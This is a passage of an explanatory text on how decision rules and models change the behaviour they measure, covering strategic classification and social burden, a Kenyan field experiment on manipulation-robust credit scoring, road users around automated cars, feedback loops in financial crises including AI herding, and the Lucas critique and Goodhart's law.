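Δ(x) = the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y).

Moving from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so a rejected person moves to the lowest-cost y that the rule accepts if the move costs less than 2. The institution wants to classify people correctly by their original features. Because it knows the costs, it can work out people's response, Δ, before choosing the rule, f. These people only want a good result for themselves, whereas an attacker may want the system to fail.

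Many systems give a score instead of a yes or no. Suppose a feature has weight θ in the score, each point of score is worth one unit to the person, and moving the feature by d costs cd². The person gains θd − cd², which is largest when θ − 2cd = 0, so the feature moves by

d = θ/(2c).

The distribution map D(θ) is then the original data shifted by θ/(2c), and its sensitivity is 1/(2c). Features that are easy to change therefore produce strong feedback.

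With θ = 2 and c = 0.5, everyone moves the feature by 2 and gains 4 points at a cost of 2 units. If the institution subtracts 4 points from every score, it recovers the old scores without losing accuracy, but everyone has borne that cost for no benefit. The correction no longer works if c = 2 for half the people. They move the feature by only 0.5 and gain one point, which puts them 3 points behind people in the other half who were no better to begin with.

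### A loan cutoff

A lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 600. A loan is worth 5 units to an applicant, and raising a score by 10 points costs 1 unit. Anyone who starts at 550 or above can therefore reach the cutoff without a net loss. If the extra points have no effect on repayment, the lender can go back to approving only people who started at 600 or above by raising the cutoff to 650, since no one else can reach it without a net loss. But an applicant who started at 600 must now spend 5 units, the full value of the loan, to get an approval that used to cost nothing.

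*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls this cost the social burden and defines it as the average minimum cost of being accepted, taken over everyone who deserves acceptance. The table shows the social burden for applicants whose original scores are spread evenly from 400 to 800, assuming that those with 600 or more would repay.

| Cutoff | Lowest original score that gets a loan | Wrong decisions | Social burden (units) |
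|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 550 | 12.5% | 0 |
| 625 | 575 | 6.3% | 0.16 |
| 650 | 600 | 0% | 0.63 |
| 700 | 650 | 12.5% | 2.5 |

Milli and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally if reaching a higher probability of repaying takes more effort and reaching a lower one takes none. Everyone who moves then goes to the accepted point that takes the least effort to reach, so any rule has the same effect as a cutoff on that probability. Raising the cutoff never makes acceptance easier for anyone. Accuracy rises up to some cutoff and then falls, and any rule more accurate than the one that ignores gaming also imposes a higher burden. They recommend choosing a cutoff between the one that ignores gaming and the most accurate one, depending on how much the burden matters.

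The burden can also be unequal. If some applicants need 2 units for every 10 points, they can climb only 25 points. At a cutoff of 650, those who started between 600 and 625 get no loan, although they would have repaid it. Milli and colleagues show that the gap in burden between advantaged and disadvantaged groups widens as the institution becomes more accurate.

The size of the burden depends on how it is defined. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) counts only what deserving people actually spend. By that measure, the burden of a cutoff of 700 is 0.63 units instead of 2.5, because applicants between 600 and 650 give up and spend nothing.

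### Gaming and improvement

If applicants gain points by paying off debts, someone who started at 550 may really become as reliable as someone at 600. The higher cutoff would then turn away good borrowers. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separate the two cases by treating each person's response as an intervention. Let Y be the quality the institution cares about, such as repayment. The improvement that a rule f produces is

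I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y].

If I(f) is above zero, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise it encourages gaming, which changes the prediction without improving the quality.

Their example is a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, or better engineers may contribute more. Both explanations can fit the same hiring records, but the rule produces better engineers only if the first is true.

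Miller and colleagues prove that nobody can reliably design good incentives without settling such questions. Suppose a company had a procedure that always found a rule to improve a given quality, or reported correctly that none exists. The company could use it to look for a rule that improves skill when applicants can change only their contributions. If the procedure finds one, contributions cause skill. If it finds none, and the two are directly linked, skill causes contributions. Repeating this for each link between variables would reveal the direction of every link, which generally can't be learned from records alone. The proof assumes that for every cause, some change to it raises its effect on average. Good incentives are still possible, since experiments can supply the causal knowledge.

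Using only features that cause the outcome is neither necessary nor sufficient for a decision rule to encourage real improvement. An exam grade doesn't cause knowledge, but it still encourages learning if studying is the easiest way to raise it. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding punctuality may not raise productivity, even though it seems as if it should.

### The Kenyan smartphone experiment

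Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, report what they believe is the first field test of rules designed to withstand gaming. They built an app that recorded how 1,557 people in Nairobi used their phones. It imitated the lending apps that were common in Kenya, which calculate credit scores from phone use. Regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so the app instead paid people weekly for appearing, based on their phone data, to have a certain characteristic, such as a high income.

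The researchers first measured how easily people could change each behaviour. In some weeks participants received the same payment whatever they did, and in others the app rewarded one randomly chosen behaviour, for example with 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing communication was easier to change than incoming. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th.

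The robust rule uses weights fitted to the behaviour expected after people respond to it. Björkegren and colleagues model the cost of changing a behaviour by d as ½cd², so a person's best response to a weight of θ on that behaviour is to change it by θ/c. Their standard rule for predicting income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, and with c = 0.035 a typical person should respond by sending 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents per text, which should lead to 3 fewer.

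In the last stage, the researchers randomly assigned people to a standard or a robust rule. They showed some people the formula and an earnings calculator, and told the others only what the app was trying to guess. The table gives the typical error in the weekly payment (the root mean squared error), averaged over all the characteristics.

| | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard rule** | $3.78 | $4.64 |
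| **Robust rule** | $3.71 | $4.13 |

The standard formula's error was 23% higher when people were shown the formula than when it was hidden. Showing them the robust formula instead led to an error only 9.3% above that of the hidden standard formula. The difference between the two formulas when shown is statistically significant (p = 0.02), though not for income alone.

This is good evidence that modelling people's responses can help, but the setting was mild. No rule had more than three features, and no weekly payment exceeded about $10. Phone data explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so the errors were large from the start. The model also predicted an error of $7.78 for the published standard rule, when the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction of $4.02 for the robust rule was much more accurate.

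### Applicants who face AI screening

Evidence about AI screening in hiring is newer and more limited. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), a qualitative study, describes job seekers who ask ChatGPT which keywords an employer's software is likely to look for and then write their applications to match. One participant feared that such filters reject the best people for lacking "the right buzzwords". The study can't show how common this practice is or whether it works. These applicants were trying to get past filters they considered biased and inaccessible, which makes it less clear that gaming a filter is cheating.

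AI assistants also reduce the cost c of producing a polished application. In the linear model, a tenfold fall in c makes the best response ten times as large, even if the employer's rule stays the same. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) cites evidence that AI assistance can make cover letters less informative. It models applicants who differ in both quality and ability to manipulate, neither of which the employer can observe. In this model, the best rule for the employer can impose substantial costs on applicants even when their reports no longer improve selection.

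People can also respond by not taking part. In experiments reported in *Better Together* (2025), employers added an AI step to recruitment, and the results suggested that this step selected partly for motivation and for how hard people were looking for work. An employer who calibrates a test on everyone who applied may therefore use it on a different group.

### Road users around automated cars

A car that always yields also follows a rule people can learn. Stepping out in front of it saves time and seems less risky once pedestrians expect it to stop.

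Surveys suggest that people would take advantage of this. *Wait or cross?* (2026) reviews an Australian questionnaire by Zhao and others (2022), in which 493 people reported a significantly stronger intention to cross in front of automated cars than human-driven ones in risky situations. In a 2024 Chinese study of 589 people, which used virtual videos, those who trusted automated cars more were also more willing to cross.

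These are stated intentions, and behaviour on real roads may differ. According to *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025), Jayaraman and others found in 2020 that pedestrians expected fully automated cars to always stop for them. But when the researchers observed real behaviour, they saw no discernible difference from how people acted around human-driven cars. People can also become more careful. In a merging experiment described in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), every driver who noticed that the automated cars behaved differently changed their driving in response. One found those cars aggressive, took more care around them and let them go ahead.

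Operators therefore can't assume they know the direction of the change, and its size is also hard to predict. *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (Al-Haideri and Farooq, 2026) models how pedestrians adjust their movements as an automated car approaches, using variables such as relative speed and the distance left to cross. The model's predictions were only moderately accurate.

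Even a modest change in behaviour can make an earlier crash rate misleading. Suppose that in a trial 2% of pedestrians who meet a fleet car step out at short range, which leads to a crash once in 10,000 times, while other encounters lead to one once in a million. The crash rate is then

0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 1 ≈ 3 per million encounters.

If the 2% becomes 6% because people learn that the cars stop, the rate rises to about 7 per million, although the cars drive exactly as before. A larger trial would detect this increase only if it ran long enough for people to adapt. If people become more careful instead, the trial overstates the danger.

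### What an institution can do

**Robust rules** account for how people will respond, but good ones can be hard to find. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for separable costs, where each set of features is assigned a number and the cost of changing features is the increase in that number. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that such costs are unrealistic because, for any two applicants, one could adopt the other's features at no cost. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard.

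The institution must also estimate the costs, though even rough estimates can help. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan paper, reports a simulation in which the squared error was 1.9 with the true costs, 10.8 with estimates twice the true costs, and nearly 4,000 with ordinary regression. The example was chosen to show how badly ordinary regression can fail. Asking people about their costs is cheaper than measuring them in an experiment. In the online appendix to the newer version (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), the predicted error in estimating income once people know the formula is $3.88 for the standard rule, $3.64 for a robust rule based on a survey, and $3.59 for a robust rule based on measured costs. The survey brought no benefit for predicting intelligence.

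On the road, a robust rule would hold the fleet to 54 km/h, the highest speed that is safe with drivers only 15 metres behind. Everyone in the lane would lose time, including those who keep 30 metres back. If some drivers closed the gap to 10 metres at the lower speed, 54 km/h would be too fast again.

Keeping the decision rule secret worked fairly well in Kenya. People who didn't know the formula for income tended, if anything, to change their behaviour in the wrong direction. But a rule can leak, and outsiders can often infer it from its decisions. Björkegren and colleagues recount a case, reported by Bloomberg in 2015, in which a fraudster studied a lender's approvals for months using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished. The lender could not have foreseen this from its past losses. Secrecy also conflicts with laws such as the EU's data protection regulation, which entitles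 people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. An automated car's behaviour can't be secret, because anyone can watch it.

Lenders often combine secrecy with retraining, but retraining has the same convergence problems here as in any performative system. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse.

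**Randomisation** can remove the reason to game a rule. In the loan example, the lender could let the chance of approval rise evenly from 0% at a score of 570 to 100% at 630. Ten more points would then raise an applicant's chance of getting a loan worth 5 units by about 17 percentage points. That increase is worth 0.83 units but costs 1, so nobody buys points. About 3.8% of decisions are wrong, compared with 12.5% at a fixed cutoff of 600, and applicants spend nothing on raising their scores.

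However, two people with the same score can get different answers by chance, and an applicant at 580 who can reapply will eventually succeed. The calculation also depends on how much effort or money each point takes. If that fell by half, gaming would be worthwhile again. Another kind of randomness leaves people unsure of the formula, but this discourages gaming only if they dislike risk, and it leaves them without a clear idea of how the institution judges them. A car that must not hit anyone cannot use randomness to decide whether to yield.

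**Features that are harder to change** directly reduce how much people adapt to the rule. In Kenya, the variability of someone's calls or texts was harder to change than the number of them. But Björkegren and colleagues found that dropping every easily changed feature discards useful information and can leave nothing that predicts the outcome. A feature that is hard to change also increases the burden on deserving people who lack it. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* describes a related model by Ashlagi and others, in which employers who can no longer rely on written applications give more weight to experience and may reject inexperienced people who would have done well. In that model, a fairly cheap additional assessment can give those applicants another chance.

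The fleet's operator could discourage drivers from leaving short gaps by passing recordings from its rear cameras to the police, but this would deter only drivers who knew about the recordings and expected a fine.

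## Financial risk models that changed the markets they measured

Unlike applicants and pedestrians, who adapt to a rule that somebody else made, the users of a financial risk model can make it false themselves. They trade on its output, and their trades move the prices that the model takes as given. One user's trades are usually too small to matter, but many users of similar models can move prices together, just as several hundred fleet cars can crowd a road that one car would not.

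The standard measure in financial risk models is value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small stated probability. If daily returns follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation (volatility) of 1%, a $100 million portfolio should lose more than $2.3 million on only one day in 100. Banks and funds estimate volatility from past prices and reduce their holdings when value at risk exceeds a limit.

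*Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) objects that financial risk models treat the market like roulette, where bets don't affect the outcome, although in a crisis it is more like poker, where they do. The paper defines endogenous risk as risk from shocks that arise and grow inside the system. This risk appears whenever people react to their surroundings and their reactions change those surroundings. The paper's example is London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed violently when it opened in June 2000. Thousands of people walking independently would almost never fall into step, but when the bridge moved a little, everyone adjusted their footing at the same moment, which pushed it further. In later tests, the sway grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, then sharply when ten more were added.

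### A forced sale

Suppose a fund holds assets worth 100, funded by 90 of debt and 10 of equity, and its assets may be worth at most ten times its equity. If the price of its assets falls by 1%, its assets are worth 99 and its equity is 9, so it can keep only 90 of assets and must sell 9.

Now suppose that every unit sold lowers the price by 0.002%. The fund's sale of 9 then lowers the price by 0.018%, which forces it to sell another 0.15 or so, and the process is practically over. But if other funds hold the same asset under the same limit, they all sell together. After a further price fall of d, a fund at its limit with assets A must sell 9·A·d. With n identical funds, each round of sales is therefore larger than the one before if

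9 · A · n · 0.00002 > 1.

When A is 90, this happens with 62 funds or more. The table assumes that each sale goes through just before the price falls.

| Identical funds | First sale per fund | Second | Third | Fourth | Total price fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0% |
| 25 | 9.0 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 9.0 | 14.6 | 19.4 | 18.2 | 15% |
| 150 | 9.0 | 21.9 | 38.8 | insolvent | 20% |

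With 100 funds, the sales eventually shrink only because the funds have little left to sell. Each ends with about 14 in assets and 1.4 in equity. Yet a stress test that assumed a 1% fall and a sale of 9 would have been almost exactly right for any one of these funds on its own.

A limit based on value at risk forces larger sales after a price fall, because it tightens as prices become more volatile. In the model in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013), a trader can hold assets per unit of equity of up to 1 divided by the value at risk per unit of assets, so a value at risk of 10% allows leverage of 10. If the first price fall raises measured volatility by a fifth, value at risk becomes 12% and the leverage limit drops to 8.3. The fund with 9 of equity can then keep only 75 in assets and must sell 24, compared with 9 if the limit had stayed at 10.

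### Volatility as a fixed point

In this model, traders choose their holdings according to the volatility they expect, and their trading helps determine the volatility that occurs. Equilibrium is the fixed point, where the two are equal. The traders don't mind risk at all, so any feedback comes from their value-at-risk limit. The rest of the market consists of investors who buy more when the price is low, and whose demand is subject to random shocks. If traders expect volatility σ̂, actual volatility is

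σ = ησ_z + (V/α²δ) · (σ̂ + V · dσ̂/dV).

Here ησ_z is the volatility that the outside shocks would cause without the traders, V is the traders' total capital, α measures how strict their limit is, and δ is the size of the other investors' sector. Inside the brackets, the first term reflects how a shock changes the traders' capital and so their permitted holdings, and the second how it changes the volatility they expect. Setting σ equal to σ̂ gives a differential equation with the solution

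σ(V) = ησ_z · w · e^(−w) · Ei(w), where w = α²δ/V

and Ei is a standard function called the exponential integral.

With the parameters that Danielsson and colleagues use for their graphs, outside shocks alone produce an annual volatility of 40%. When the traders' capital is 25, volatility is only about 6% because they absorb most of the shocks. It rises to 28% when capital is 12.5 and to 59% when capital is 4, although the outside shocks stay the same. Someone who estimates risk from prices when traders have plenty of capital will therefore find very little. The parameters are only roughly calibrated, so the way volatility changes with capital matters more than the exact figures.

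### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

Portfolio insurance limits losses on shares by imitating a put option, the right to sell at a fixed price. The investor sells some shares or stock index futures whenever the market falls and buys some back whenever it rises. The method assumes that prices move in small steps and that the investor can always trade at the current price.

The US Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) estimated that portfolio insurance programmes covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. Pension funds that relied on these programmes had bought more shares during the boom, expecting to sell quickly if prices fell. Between 14 and 16 October 1987, after bad trade figures and a proposal to end tax benefits for takeovers, the market fell by about 10%. The portfolio insurers' formulas then required sales of at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4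 billion. Other traders could work out that more sales were coming, and sold first.

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. Portfolio insurers sold $4 billion of index futures, more than 40% of the volume not traded by market makers, and three of them sold nearly $2 billion of shares. By ten o'clock, stocks that made up 30% of the S&P 500 index had still not opened for trading. Neither of the method's assumptions still held. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms wrote of an "illusion of liquidity" that had led investors to adopt strategies the market could not support.

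*Counterperformativity*, by the sociologists MacKenzie and Bamford, uses the crash as its main example of a model becoming less true through use. A performative prediction can help bring about the outcome it predicts, whereas using a counterperformative model "actively undermines the postulates of the model". In the crash, hedging based on option pricing theory destroyed the smooth price movements that the theory assumes.

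Accounts differ on how much of the crash this explains. According to *Stock Market Crashes* (1993), perhaps the most widely held view was that portfolio insurance and related trading turned a moderate decline into a crash. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission listed several ways in which portfolio insurers' sales may have done harm, while the Chicago Mercantile Exchange considered them only one of many sources of selling. The acting head of the futures regulator said that the trading records did not fit a downward spiral. Carlson also cites other causes, including demands for collateral about ten times their usual size and delays that left investors unsure whether their orders had gone through. In a survey by the economist Robert Shiller, many investors said they had reacted more to the price falls than to any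 news, a feedback loop that can occur without formula-based selling. Portfolio insurers' sales made up roughly 15% of the day's trading in shares and futures, which is enough to make a fall much worse, but most of the selling came from other investors.

### Long-Term Capital Management in 1998

The American hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) bet that the prices of closely related bonds would converge. It bought the higher-yielding bond, which was harder to trade, and sold the other short, so that gains and losses from general changes in interest rates would cancel out. The strategy depended on the two prices staying as closely related as in the past and on the fund being able to keep its positions until they converged. At the start of 1998, LTCM had about $4.7 billion of equity and $125 billion in assets, so a loss of just under 4% on those assets would have bankrupted it.

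Danielsson and Shin recount that LTCM's success attracted imitators, which reduced the profit on each trade. Calm markets also gave traders a false sense of security, so they borrowed more, which reduced profits further. In July the investment bank Salomon Brothers disbanded its bond arbitrage desk, and traders began to unwind their positions. This lowered the prices of the bonds they had bought and raised the prices of those they had sold short, so others with the same positions lost money and some were forced to unwind too. LTCM lost most of its equity, and in September a group of 14 banks and brokers put in $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse.

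Another explanation for the collapse is bad luck, since Russia defaulted on its debt in August and investors everywhere rushed into the safest bonds. Danielsson and Shin reply that with so many leveraged copies of the same trade, some small shock was bound to set off a collapse eventually. The two explanations are compatible, because a spiral needs an initial shock. Danielsson and Shin's account is also a narrative, without data on who held which positions.

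The evidence is better for a related episode that October. Many funds had borrowed yen cheaply to buy dollar assets. In one week, the dollar fell about 15% against the yen but less than 2% against the German mark. Bad news about the American economy should have weakened the dollar against both currencies. The difference suggests that funds were hurrying to buy yen and repay their loans, although news from Japan could account for part of it.

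### Quantitative funds in August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, hedge funds that pick shares by statistical rules suffered large losses, even though the American stock market ended the week slightly higher. These funds balance the shares they buy against shares they sell short, so that market movements cancel out. Their risk estimates assumed that other funds' trades would not move all their positions against them at once.

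The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo reconstructed a simple strategy of this kind from public prices. Without borrowing, it lost nearly 7% between Tuesday and Thursday and gained about 6% on Friday. They suggested that at least one large fund had sold its positions in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments, and that this hurt every fund with similar positions. Prices would hardly have recovered within a day if the funds' forecasts had instead stopped working, so the reversal is good evidence of forced selling. The evidence is still indirect, since Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' holdings.

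### AI in markets

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, a paper they revised in 2025, study a game in which investors must decide whether to run or stay after a shock. A crisis occurs if the share who run reaches θ, the resilience of the system. Staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis. AI investors always get out in time if they run, whereas people succeed only with probability p. If AI makes up a share μ of investors, a crisis occurs whenever θ is below

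θ* = (c/b) · [(1 − μ)p + μ].

With c/b = 0.5 and p = 0.6, the threshold is 0.3 without AI and 0.4 when half the investors are AI. A system with a resilience of 0.35 would survive in the first case and fail in the second. The result depends on speed, so any faster way to exit would have the same effect. Danielsson and Uthemann also expect AI systems that share data and designs to act alike more often, and they think AI will absorb small shocks and amplify large ones. All of this is theory, and they do not estimate p or μ from market data.

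Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, combine performative prediction with herding. In their model, AI traders receive similar signals, their trades move prices, and prices feed back into the value of the asset. The strength of the loop is

r = φρβ/λ′,

where φ is the share of institutions using AI, ρ the correlation of their signals, β the feedback from prices to value, and λ′ the effect of trades on prices. Extreme losses grow by a factor of 1/(1 − r). (The forced-sale example follows nearly the same rule. With 25 funds, each round of sales is about 0.4 times the previous one, and 1/(1 − 0.4) is about 1.7.) They put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger.

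That range comes from the model, whose parameters they could estimate only indirectly. Their figure for β, for example, also reflects ordinary learning by investors. They did measure how similar the portfolios of large American investment managers are, on a scale where identical portfolios score 1. The average rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in 2016–2022, and reached 0.131 during the Covid crisis. They link the rise to AI with statistical methods that they call suggestive. The increase is small, and quarterly holdings can't show whether managers sell at the same moment. Their figures for intraday price movements during recent crashes are simulated.

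### Remedies

Circuit breakers halt trading when prices fall too far. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms recommended them after the 1987 crash, but the evidence from the crash itself is mixed. On the Monday, some traders sold faster for fear of being locked in after news spread that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission had mentioned a possible halt. On Tuesday, share prices began to recover when the Chicago exchanges suspended trading in index futures and options, then fell again when the futures markets reopened. A halt gives buyers time to arrive but does not change anyone's leverage, so the fund with 99 in assets and 9 of equity must still sell 9 when trading resumes.

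Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, doubts that trading halts will work as well against AI, which may anticipate them. He also warns that institutions may come to depend too heavily on AI systems to be able to switch them off. He and Uthemann propose that central banks commit to lending automatically once prices fall by a set amount. This would give traders less reason to run, but a badly designed trigger could let them take larger risks at the central bank's expense.

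Buffers prevent forced sales only if firms are allowed to use them. Suppose the fund starts with 12.5 of equity for its 100 in assets, a leverage of 8. If the limit is 10, prices can fall by 2.8% before the fund has to sell anything. But if a regulator requires leverage of no more than 8 at all times, a 1% fall forces the fund to sell 7 of its assets. Danielsson and colleagues compare this to a story by the economist Charles Goodhart, in which a traveller arrives at a station late at night and the only taxi refuses to take him because the rules require one taxi to be at the stand at all times.

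British regulators have relaxed such a rule. Life insurers normally had to show that they could survive a further 25% fall in the market, but regulators suspended this test for several weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Relaxing a rule is dangerous because it also gives firms that really are insolvent more time to lose money. Regulators also don't control every limit, since banks set their own for traders, and lenders and clearing houses demand more collateral when prices fall.

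Making models more diverse addresses the cause most directly. Meng and Chen calculate that lowering the correlation between AI signals from 0.7 to 0.3, with some change in adoption, would reduce their loss multiplier from 1.52 to 1.08. But in their more detailed simulation, capping the correlation at 0.5 helped only modestly. Slowing down trades made the worst outcomes worse, because fast traders withdrew and slow ones could not replace them.

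Different models can also share the same weakness. The funds in the forced-sale example would sell together even if their forecasts differed, because they hold the same asset and have the same leverage limit. A regulator would therefore have to check what firms hold and what would force them to sell, as well as which software they use.

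## The Lucas critique and models that fail when policy changes

A government that chooses policy with an economic model can make the model false by changing what people expect, just as traders made their risk models false by moving market prices. People decide how much to spend, invest or produce partly by predicting what the government will do, so their behaviour changes when policy does. The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the large economic models of the time ignored this, and that simulating new policies with them gave "no useful information" about the policies' real effects.

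Those models had the form

y′ = F(y, x, b, e),

where y is the present state of the economy, x the policy variables (such as taxes), e random shocks and y′ the state in the next period. The numbers b describe behaviour, for example how much of an extra dollar of income people spend. Economists estimated b from past data and then simulated the model with different values of x. This works only if b stays the same under every policy. But b reflects decisions that people made while expecting the old policy. If R is the rule by which the government sets x, then b is really b(R), much as the data in performative prediction are really D(θ).

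One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machines. Suppose a machine costs 100 and loses 15% of its value each year, and capital costs 14% a year, so using the machine for a year costs 29. A permanent 10% credit lowers the price of every machine to 90 and the yearly cost to 26.1. If the credit lasts only one year, a firm buys at 90, and the used machine is worth 85 at the end of the year because new ones cost 100 again, so the year's use costs only 17.6. The temporary credit reduces the yearly cost by 11.4, compared with 2.9 for the permanent one. An economist who assumes that firms see every credit as permanent will therefore badly underestimate their response to a temporary one. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, Lucas calculated that the true effect would be about 4.5 times the standard estimate, or somewhat less with realistic delays in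 investment.

Lucas did not deny that the models forecast well. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and correcting them for recent errors, so their estimate of b changed as people's behaviour gradually changed. This improves forecasts for the next few quarters, but it provides no evidence about how people will behave under a policy they have not yet experienced.

### The trade-off between inflation and unemployment

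The most important case was the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. According to Lucas, forecasting models had included some version of it since 1955. They implied that a government could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps objected that people would come to expect the higher inflation, and that unemployment would then return to its usual level.

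In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment both rose. Lucas observed that the estimated curves had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation but not the unfavourable shift that followed. Milbourne (1990), in *Money and Finance*, recounts that high inflation and the arguments of Friedman and others turned opinion against using monetary policy to steer output and employment. By the time of Goodhart's *The Objectives for, and Conduct of, Monetary Policy in the 1990s* (1992), economists generally accepted that there was no trade-off between inflation and output growth in the medium or long term.

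### Surprise inflation

Lucas's *Some International Evidence on Output-Inflation Tradeoffs* (1973) had already supplied a mechanism. Producers sell in separate markets, and each sees only the price in its own. When the price of bread rises, a baker can't tell whether bread has become more valuable compared with other goods or all prices have risen. Only the first is a reason to bake more. The best the baker can do is estimate from experience how much of the rise is due to each.

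Let t be the variance of relative prices and s the variance of the general price level around what people expected. The baker should then attribute a share t/(s + t) of any unexpected rise to the relative price. If producers increase output by γ per cent for each 1% rise in their relative price, then across all markets

output above trend = γ · t/(s + t) · (actual price level − expected price level).

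With γ = 1, t = 1 and s = 1, the response is 0.5, so an unexpected 4% rise in prices raises output by 2%. Suppose the government tries to repeat this gain by producing larger surprises, until s is 9. The response falls to 0.1, and the same 4% surprise now raises output by only 0.4%. The typical surprise has grown from 1% to 3%, but its effect on output has shrunk from 0.5% to 0.3%.

A steady policy of higher inflation achieves nothing at all. Suppose inflation has averaged 2%, with unpredictable variations, and s is 1. An economist will find that output was 0.5% above trend in years with 3% inflation and 1% above it in years with 4%, and will fit the line

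output above trend = 0.5 × (inflation − 2%).

The line may fit decades of data well. It predicts that permanent inflation of 6% would keep output 2% above trend. But once people expect 6% inflation, it no longer surprises them, and output returns to trend. More data from the old policy would make the economist more confident in the wrong prediction.

Lucas tested the theory on 18 countries, using data from 1951 to 1967. In the United States, a 1% rise in total spending raised real output by 0.91% in the same year. In Argentina, where spending growth was about 24 times as variable, the effect was 0.011%. He concluded that the trade-off "tends to fade away the more frequently it is used".

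The contrast is striking, but it depends on Argentina and Paraguay, the only countries with highly volatile spending. Lucas acknowledged that the sample in effect provided two points. The other sixteen countries show little sign of the pattern. Canada, for instance, had the most volatile spending among them but the third-highest response. Argentina and Paraguay also had by far the highest average inflation, about 22% and 16% a year. Firms probably change their prices more often when inflation is that high, which would weaken the effect of spending on output even if no producer was fooled.

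In the United States, the relation between inflation and output growth changed from positive to negative over three decades. In *Demand Variability, Supply Shocks and the Output-Inflation Tradeoff*, Froyen and Waud attribute the change to supply shocks, such as higher energy prices, and to the variability of inflation, which may reduce normal output. They find no significant role for Lucas's mechanism.

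### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, formulated a related principle in a paper for a 1975 conference volume of the Reserve Bank of Australia. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

The Bank had recently seen this happen. In 1970 its economists, Goodhart among them, found a fairly stable relation between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. Partly because of this finding, the Bank replaced direct limits on lending with control through interest rates in 1971. A later Bank paper, which Hacche describes in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974), still called such equations "a useful guide for monetary policy". But in 1972 and 1973 the broad money supply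 grew far faster than the 1970 equation implied. Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart thought the new rules explained much of the growth, because they had encouraged banks to compete for deposits by paying higher interest.

The Lucas critique overlaps with Goodhart's law, but it specifies a mechanism, people's expectations, and so indicates how a relation will shift. It applies even when nobody is trying to control the variables in the relation. Goodhart's law is a broader rule of thumb that doesn't specify a mechanism. For example, if a central bank limits one measure of money, banks can offer accounts that the measure leaves out, and the measure's relation to other economic variables fails even if people's expectations don't change. *Goodhart's law* (2018), apparently by Goodhart, adds that authorities may also change their own behaviour so that they can claim to have met a target.

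### Testing whether a relation survives

In 1983 Engle, Hendry and Richard made the question testable with a concept called super exogeneity. Suppose an economist wants to explain y, such as output, by x, such as inflation. One can split their joint distribution into two parts:

P(y, x) = P(y | x; a) · P(x; r).

The numbers a describe how y depends on x, and the numbers r describe how x behaves, which depends on policy. The variable x is weakly exogenous if the economist can estimate a without losing information by ignoring how x behaves. It is super exogenous if, in addition, a stays the same when policy changes r. A super exogenous variable can be one that the government controls. *Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis* (Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon, 1998) discusses what these conditions imply for policy analysis.

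To test for super exogeneity, the economist finds dates when r changed and checks whether a changed too. In the inflation example, suppose that policy raises average inflation from 2% to 6% and s stays at 1. The fitted line then shifts from 0.5 × inflation − 1 to 0.5 × inflation − 3, so inflation is not super exogenous. If the line had not moved, that would have been evidence against the Lucas critique for this relation. The data must include an actual change of policy, because stability under an unchanged policy doesn't show whether the line would stay the same if policy changed.

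Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected all the articles in the Social Science Citation Index that cite Lucas's 1976 paper. They found "virtually no evidence" that confirmed the critique empirically. Their own test on British money demand found evidence against it, and they report that numerous other studies did too.

Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, replied that the super exogeneity test is too weak. Lindé simulated an economy in which the critique matters quantitatively and found that the test could not detect it in small samples.

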